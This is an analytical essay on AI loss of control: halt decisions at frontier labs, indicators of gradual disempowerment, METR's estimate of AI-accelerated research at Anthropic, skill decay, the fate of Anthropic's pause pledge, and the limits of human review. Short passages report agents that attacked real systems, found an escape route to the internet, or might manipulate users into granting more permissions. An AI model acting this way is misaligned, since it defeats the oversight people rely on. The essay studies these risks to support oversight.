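On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

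OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about this, which makes the story less reassuring. An executive who delays a release gives up some revenue but can still use the model to write code and do research, and rivals might not find out how good it is. Halting internal use or training would hurt the company far more, because it would lose its best tool while competitors kept theirs. If executives compromise with worried staff, they will probably do so by withholding a model from customers, which does little to address the danger of a model used inside the company.

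The report shows that warnings are reaching people outside the companies. Employees are voicing doubts before a disaster, in enough detail for journalists to describe the disagreement. But the report doesn't show whether executives share those doubts or what evidence would persuade them to stop.

OpenAI let a suspicious run continue in June and paused some training in August, after the break-in had become public. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic refused a request about Fable but obeyed an order. Anthropic may have been right to refuse, and these are only a few decisions, but they suggest that companies are more willing to stop after visible harm or when legally compelled than in response to a disputed warning.

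Executives could even welcome an order to halt. A chief executive who stops alone has to explain to investors why a rival is now ahead. A legal order would spare them that explanation, and if it covered every leading company, none would lose its position by stopping. This may be partly why Amodei wants the government to have the power to order a halt, and it means that officials should not wait for executives to volunteer.

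Officials might also have more public support for a halt than they expect. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. People may feel differently once a shutdown disrupts their own work, so the poll is better evidence of support for giving the order than for keeping it in place.

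### How to find out

Better exercises could answer much of this question. Researchers would recruit people who hold the relevant posts, give them a warning before anyone in the scenario had died, and record whether they ordered a halt and how long they took. Some groups would have clear legal power to order a halt, while others would have to improvise. The researchers could also vary the strength of the evidence, how much would be lost by stopping, and how close the nearest rival was. At least some of the warnings should be false, to test whether groups also order halts when they shouldn't.

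Four runs are far too few for this. Suppose a clear legal power raised the share of committees ordering a halt from 50% to 80%. Researchers would need about 40 committees with the power and 40 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With 12 people in each, that is nearly 1,000 participants. RAND's format makes a study of this size easier, since it takes two hours and needs no preparation. Asking players to write down their own decisions before the discussion would provide more data, although people may behave differently once a colleague objects.

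Real decisions would be better evidence than any game. Companies could give an outside body a record of every serious alert, including who saw it, what they decided and how long that took. It would have to include cases where they carried on, because those help show how strong a warning has to be before they stop. The US government could also publish the June letter and say when it first learned of the weakness in Fable, which would show how long it took to decide.

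The results would affect how governments should spend their money. If committees order a halt quickly once they have the power, passing a law that gives them that power is the most urgent task. If committees with that power still wait for proof, governments should rely less on judgement in the moment and more on rules that make stopping the default, as OpenAI's new rule does.

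## Can gradual erosion be measured before it is hard to reverse?

An order to halt a model is timestamped, so investigators can later work out how long officials took to give it. No similar record shows when a ministry became unable to manage without AI. Guarding against gradual erosion therefore requires indicators that detect a loss of control while it is still fairly easy to reverse.

Researchers have a lot of data on how much people use AI and how much work they delegate to it, but very little on whether people could still do that work themselves, which largely determines how hard delegation would be to reverse. Individual institutions could measure this with fairly modest resources, but a trustworthy measure for a whole society is much further off.

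### What to track in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems in which they expect people to lose influence. The right-hand column gives one way each group of indicators could mislead.

| System | What they would track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP, a separate AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, unsupervised spending by AI, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Labour's share can fall because of trade, monopoly or weak unions |
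| Culture | The share of popular content that AI mostly creates, how many people have relationships with AI and how deep these go, and how well AI can persuade people, move them or invent ideologies | People may use AI to express ideas of their own |
| State | The complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how far democratic procedures still change outcomes | Parliaments wrote incomprehensible laws long before AI |

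Monitoring would also cover the use of AI where one kind of power turns into another, as in lobbying and financial regulation.

Some of these measures would be hard to define, let alone collect. Suppose a bank's loan officer signs 200 AI recommendations a day and rejects two. The bank could truthfully report that a human made every decision, or that AI made 99% of them. One open research question that Kulveit and colleagues list is how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

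### Labour's share of American income

Government statisticians have measured labour's share of income for decades, and in the United States it is at a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

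The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts a fall in labor's share of income, but most of the US decline since 1960 came before anyone could buy a capable AI system, too early for AI to explain it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the share for businesses outside farming. It was 66.2% at the end of 1960, mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards, and 53.7% in early 2026.

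Even a fall in labour's share of income that AI had clearly caused would be ambiguous evidence about control, because power might only be moving from workers to shareholders. The share could also hold steady while people lost control. For example, if a loan officer stops exercising any judgement but keeps the same salary, labour's share doesn't change.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI research matters more than most delegated work because whoever does it shapes the next generation of AI systems. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined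 internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is an internal index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

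Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what this implies about the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. They would have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds.

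Speeding up researchers' work has a limited effect because they also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, work and experiments matter equally, so researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms. She takes that improvement to be two to three times, allowing for uncertainty, so the work has to speed up four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

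Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm this. But in May, METR (2026) gave little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic staff because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

These estimates measure pace, which is only indirect evidence about control. If a researcher produces ten times as much as before but reads no faster, she can personally check only about a tenth as much of each result. That would be a loss of oversight unless she had a better way to check. The published estimates do not show whether researchers have one, who chooses the experiments, or how well the company's staff could continue without AI.

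The assessment also shows how much outsiders can miss. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

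Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator with unusual access and a company with all the data could therefore interpret the same indicator differently when it was close to the threshold.

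### How much autonomy and judgement users hand over

Anthropic also studied how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes software, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%.

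Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. A tracker that recorded only approvals would have counted this change as a loss of control, when it may have been a more effective way to exercise control. The study cannot show whether these users would notice a subtle mistake, or whether they could have written the software themselves.

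In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to lost control. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, some users asked Claude to write a message to their partner and appeared to send it word for word. Severe potential for distortion was found in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but it was more common in discussions of relationships and became more frequent over time. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so companies cannot rely on complaints to reveal the problem.

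This is the most direct evidence available about people handing over their judgement, but it measures potential rather than outcomes. The researchers could see what Claude wrote but not what the user thought a week later, so they couldn't tell whether someone who copied one difficult message was learning how to write the next one.

### What happens to skills

The best-known field study of skill loss comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI on 1,443 patients in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

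This is much closer to a measure of control than any usage figure, because it shows how people perform without the AI. It is still only moderately strong evidence. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would have recovered with practice.

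*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

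The design is stronger than the Polish study's, but the sample is small and the experiment covers a single short session. It also concerns people who never acquire a skill, a problem that may matter more in the long run as experienced staff retire.

### Baselines, other causes and hidden losses

Nobody has agreed on what level of human influence counts as normal, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they lack external reference points for many of these systems. Arms inspectors have an easier job because they can take physical measurements of weapons, while no instrument can measure a parliament's influence over its budget. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

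Even the labour share has no obvious baseline. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses one measure, and the 49.6% figure comes from another. Comparing 49.6% with 60% gives a fall of more than ten points, but part of that fall comes from switching series. An institution can avoid this problem by using its own performance on a set date as the baseline. It needs to record that performance soon, because nobody can reconstruct it after the experienced staff have left.

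Indicators also change for reasons unrelated to control. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new type of model can therefore speed up progress even if humans do all the research, and METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

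Sahoo suggests tracking how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations, and treats a decline as a sign that they are losing the capacity to do so. But the rate can also fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that officials used to challenge all 100 mistaken recommendations in every 1,000, and now challenge 20. The AI may now make only 20 mistakes, all of which they catch, or it may still make 100, of which they miss 80. An agency could tell these cases apart by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its staff find.

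The hardest problem is that people often discover they have lost an ability only when they try to use it. A tax office that relies on AI issues the same assessments whether or not its inspectors could still produce them without it. If the Polish centres had used AI for every patient, they would have had no figures showing how their doctors performed without it. Sahoo's other proxies, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how much slower people are than AI at making decisions, might give some warning, but even long-serving experts can lose skills they never practise.

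### Three per cent a year or eight

How often an institution needs to test its staff depends on how fast unused skills fade. If a skill loses a fraction *r* of its remaining strength each year, the fraction left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and the time it takes to halve is

*half-life* = ln(2) / −ln(1 − *r*)

In Sahoo's model, the skill of an institution that delegates all its decisions declines by 8% a year at baseline and 3% a year in the slow case. At those rates alone, it halves in about 8.3 and 22.8 years respectively. If the institution does not use its remaining capacity at all, the model subtracts another 9% a year at baseline, for a total of 17%.

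Suppose an agency tests its staff once a year, starting before it adopts AI, and reacts when performance has fallen by at least 10%. For simplicity, assume the tests are perfectly accurate.

| Rate of loss | Time to halve | First test that shows a 10% fall | Time left before half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 22.8 years | Year 4 | 18.8 years |
| 8% a year | 8.3 years | Year 2 | 6.3 years |
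| 17% a year | 3.7 years | Year 1 | 2.7 years |
| 10% a month | 6.6 months | Year 1 | None, since half was gone five months earlier |

Whether yearly testing gives useful warning or false reassurance depends on the assumed rate of erosion. If it takes three years to train a new caseworker, yearly testing gives enough warning at 3% or 8% a year. At 17% a year the warning comes slightly too late, and at 10% a month it is useless.

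The evidence for the assumed rates is poor. Sahoo cites studies in which individual skills fade by 5–20% a month, yet assumes 8–12% a year for institutions. Even 5% a month compounds to 46% a year. Institutions may well lose skills more slowly than individuals, because they have manuals and colleagues to draw on, but Sahoo does not explain how the institutional rate was derived. For the decay of complex skills, Sahoo cites a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo also cites a 1989 book for an 8% annual loss when Britain privatised prisons, but the country's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

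The Polish result would imply a much faster rate if the decline was steady. Adenoma detection fell by about 21% in relative terms over roughly three months, and at that pace it would halve in about nine months. The decline was probably not steady, since the doctors may have lost some vigilance at once and then levelled off, but two measurements are too few to tell. Until better data exist, it seems wise to test every few months at first and move to yearly tests only if the results change slowly.

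### Kasirzadeh's reply to the sceptics

Kasirzadeh proposes both better-targeted monitoring and a research programme in response to the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Researchers would simulate how disruptions spread and reinforce each other, and look for early warning signals that society was becoming unstable. She acknowledges that they still have to build models in which feedback changes over time, check them against history and experiments, and find out which signals appear before a critical threshold.

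This is a weak answer to someone who doubts the warnings would come in time, because it mostly describes work nobody has done. Sahoo's model is an early attempt at this kind of simulation, and it shows how easily such simulations can mislead. In the model, recovery becomes impractical after 8–12 years if decay is fast and after 40–50 years if it is slow. Sahoo finds it reassuring that every scenario reaches this point. But the basic equation only allows human capacity to stay level or fall, so it could hardly have produced a recovery.

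Such a model is also hard to check against history. Sahoo uses the US federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024, or about 52%. But the federal government spent around $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would have been closer to 5%. Even correct figures would show only how much the government spent on prevention, not whether its officials were still good at it.

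A more modest version of Kasirzadeh's reply avoids these problems. Testing whether a tax office can still assess a tax return doesn't require predicting how hundreds of disruptions will combine. If offices, hospitals and courts all began to fail such tests in the same few years, governments would have good reason to worry about society as a whole, even without a model of how the failures were connected. This approach would miss harm that leaves everyone's skills intact, such as when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes and so gives less weight to their votes.

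### A month without AI

The most informative test would be to take AI away from a random sample of work at regular intervals and see how well the work is done without it. For example, if a benefits agency with 40 offices were about to adopt AI, each office would first decide a set of test cases unaided, as a baseline. Half the offices, chosen at random, would then handle one day's cases a month without AI, while the others would use AI throughout. Every three months, all the offices would repeat the unaided test with new cases of similar difficulty.

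The agency would record accuracy, speed and how many planted errors staff caught. To protect claimants, the AI could keep working in the background, and supervisors could correct serious mistakes before decisions went out. Once a year, a few offices would work without AI for a full month, because staff can often get through a single day by postponing difficult cases.

Smaller declines take more test cases to detect. If staff initially decide 90% of cases correctly, the agency would need about 350 cases in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% relative decline at the usual significance level, and about 2,200 to detect a 3% one. A national agency could manage this easily, but small hospitals would have to pool their results.

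The trial also has to measure recovery, because losing a skill matters little if people can regain it in two weeks. Offices whose performance had fallen would retrain some of their staff, and the agency would time their return to the baseline. Repeating this each year would show whether recovery was slowing, which is probably the best single warning that delegation is becoming hard to reverse.

After about five years, the agency could check whether ordinary indicators, such as the share of cases that AI decides or the rate at which staff challenge it, had predicted which offices would decline. If they had, other agencies could track those indicators, which are easy to collect, and run exercises only occasionally. If skills fell without any change in the indicators, agencies would have to keep relying on the exercises. If skills regularly fell faster than staff could rebuild them, even with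 tests every three months, tracking would reveal the decline too late, and governments would have to limit delegation before they saw any.

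## Do precommitted thresholds and limits on delegation hold under pressure?

Institutions usually set thresholds and limits on delegation while these are easy to keep. They become harder to keep later, when a pause would let rivals catch up or when a ministry would have to pay people for work that AI does more cheaply.

Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case of precommitted thresholds under pressure. The company kept its commitments while they were manageable, dropped the most demanding one before it had to meet it, and later slowed down voluntarily. Limits on delegation have a shorter record, but experiments suggest that people who formally approve an AI system's decisions often miss its mistakes.

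### What a threshold commitment consists of

A threshold commitment needs an indicator, a level, an action that must follow, someone to verify that the level has been reached, and a rule about who may waive the action. A benefits agency, for example, might measure the share of test cases that staff decide correctly without AI. If the share fell below 80%, the agency would stop delegating further work to AI until retrained staff passed the test. An outside auditor would mark the tests. Only the minister could waive the pause, and would have to explain the decision to parliament.

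A weakness in any part can make the whole rule ineffective. If the agency chooses its own test cases, it can keep the score above 80% by choosing easy ones. If the required action is to "review the situation", the agency can comply without changing anything. The easiest way to avoid the required action is probably to change the rule shortly before the score reaches the threshold, because then nobody has to admit to breaking it.

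### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

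The pledge led Anthropic to build filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and, in May 2025, to activate its third level of safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. This was feasible because, by its own account, the burden was reasonable. Anthropic had left the fourth level and beyond largely undefined, so nobody knew what the most demanding commitments would require.

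Anthropic also adjusted its rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In the month it activated the third level, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Each change had a defensible reason, such as avoiding rushed tests, but both made the policy easier to comply with.

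Anthropic does not seem to have paused training under the pledge in the two and a half years it was in force. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a more demanding threshold, the one for automating AI research. But it said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

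### Dropping the pledge in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, according to Firstpost.

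Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND considered the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

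Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The first condition is hard to meet when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. So the policy now requires a delay mainly when it would do Anthropic little competitive damage.

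Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers saw a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Semafor quotes an executive's reply that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That is a serious argument, but competition was already a reason to doubt the pledge in 2023. Anthropic had hoped other companies and governments would follow, and to some extent they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU began to require companies to publish such frameworks. But AI safety made little progress with the US federal government, and Anthropic still thought rivals might carry on if it paused alone. People valued the pledge because it was supposed to hold in this situation. Anthropic deserves some credit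 for changing the policy openly. As it pointed out, it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, and outsiders would have found that much harder to notice.

### The threshold is met

The threshold for AI-accelerated progress also changed several times. In February, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update.

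According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the current threshold if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

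Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and announced its conclusion in filings for investors. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the earlier one concerned only that model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

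Letting expectations count is good design, since benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But it makes the judgement harder for outsiders to check. METR, which measured roughly a doubling at Anthropic, said the company's redactions prevented it from discussing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold does not require a pause. Under the February policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also plans to publish its findings and have at least one outside party review them. The company publicly grades its progress on these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished the work on attacking its own safeguards in October, almost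 three months ahead of schedule. This is encouraging, though the goal did not require Anthropic to give up a model or a customer.

Outside review comes late in the process. In the February version, the chief executive and a senior safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a model. For example, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

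Someone also has to check that the required action is working, because a company can believe it is meeting a commitment when it isn't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had slowed down anyway. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted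 the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had separately held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The limit on staff matters most for loss of control because it restricts the model's use inside the company, not only its sale to customers.

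These are real drawbacks, but the effect on pace is modest. If a company is progressing at twice its old rate, a complete stop for six weeks would lower its average for the year to about 1.8 times the old rate. It would have to stop for half the year to bring that average down to the old rate. Delaying one training run slows it less than a complete stop, because researchers can keep working with the models they have.

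In the summer, Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks, and OpenAI for two weeks, after their agents attacked real systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed those pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. His criticism also applies to the November delay, because in each case executives decided at the time to slow down and no threshold fixed in advance required it.

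The delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic critics. In October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing as meaning that it would take most steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic took one such step alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz still considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and thinks that by racing to the front the company encourages others to race too. Amodei answers that a leading company can raise other companies' standards, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

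A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But executives will tend to choose moments when a pause would do the company little harm, and rivals who cannot predict the pause have no reason to plan their own.

### OpenAI's higher bar

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats AI-accelerated research in nearly the opposite way. Its "critical" level is much harder to reach but requires much stronger action.

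| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for AI research | None until 2024 | Two years of progress in one | An AI system better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for months |
| Required action | Pause if safeguards are not ready | Security research, logs, tests and outside review | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
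| Who decides whether it is met | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who may change the rule | The board, after consulting a trust set up to protect the company's mission | The same | OpenAI |

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce any adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This resembles Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026, but OpenAI included the exception before it needed it.

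OpenAI's framework is better as written because it still requires a halt. But a company that reached the critical level would be making progress five times as fast as in 2024, so it would lose far more progress in each week of a halt than it would today. The pressure on Anthropic's pledge became too strong at a much lower level. OpenAI has also been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have dropped the halt by the time the critical level is reached.

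### Restricting what a system can reach and do

Limits on delegation avoid one of Anthropic's problems because nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed an ambiguous capability threshold. Stix and colleagues focused on deployment context, affordances and permissions for this reason. For example, an auditor can check which accounts an AI system can log in to without knowing how intelligent the system is.

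In Stix and colleagues' framework, an organisation first decides whether the deployment setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and traces how a failure might spread to connected systems. Next, it asks whether the task needs each affordance and what else the system could do with it. Finally, it weighs the benefit of any permission beyond the minimum against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

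Applying the framework to OpenAI's tests would have meant treating AI research as a high-stakes setting and asking what else the agents could do with Artifactory. This might have exposed their escape route to the internet, but only if someone had thought of it before the agents found it. A safer rule is to block all connections by default and allow only specific ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic now does this with most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, though it announced the change only after its own incidents.

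Even if people resist the pressure to loosen these limits, AI systems may exploit weaknesses to widen their own access. Stix and colleagues treat each further change in a system's abilities or access, once it has enough access to cause a loss of control, as another chance for that to happen. A 2% yearly chance of disaster would add up to about 33% over 20 years, and a 0.5% yearly chance to about 10%. Because the risk accumulates, permissions need regular review.

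According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November filing, Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding. The company was also considering a policy change to preserve human control. Until it defines "substantial", this limit on delegation is a statement of intent that nobody can audit.

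### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Laws on delegation mostly rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. It also requires measures that keep reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

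A company might try to escape that restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes is discouraging. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

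| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If a hospital's AI made 20 mistakes in 1,000 scans, reviewers who performed like this would leave 11 to 16 of them uncorrected. The experiment was small, and only five of the radiologists were very experienced. Real mistakes would also be rarer than the experiment's 12 in 40, which could make reviewers less alert. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found a smaller effect across several studies of medical decision support: wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

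Reviewers do better when they have information of their own. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could see case records as well as the score.

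As AI improves, human review will probably add less accuracy. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A rule that keeps a human in the process because humans catch errors will therefore become harder to defend. The stronger reason to keep one is that somebody must have the authority and skill to change course, but a person who approves recommendations all day may lose both.

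In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly could not do what the policies expected, and that requiring oversight could make a flawed system look legitimate. He proposed that agencies show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. This is a sensible standard for limits on delegation generally, and agencies could meet it by planting errors and checking whether the people overseeing the system catch them.

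### Human control of military decisions

Governments' most prominent promises about human control concern military matters. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

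The nuclear promise is narrow and probably fairly robust, because neither government has much to gain from letting a machine launch its missiles. Bessent's version covers far more, including decisions where waiting for a person could lose a battle. It also does not define involvement. An officer who approves 300 targets in a 12-hour shift is involved in every decision but has less than two and a half minutes for each.

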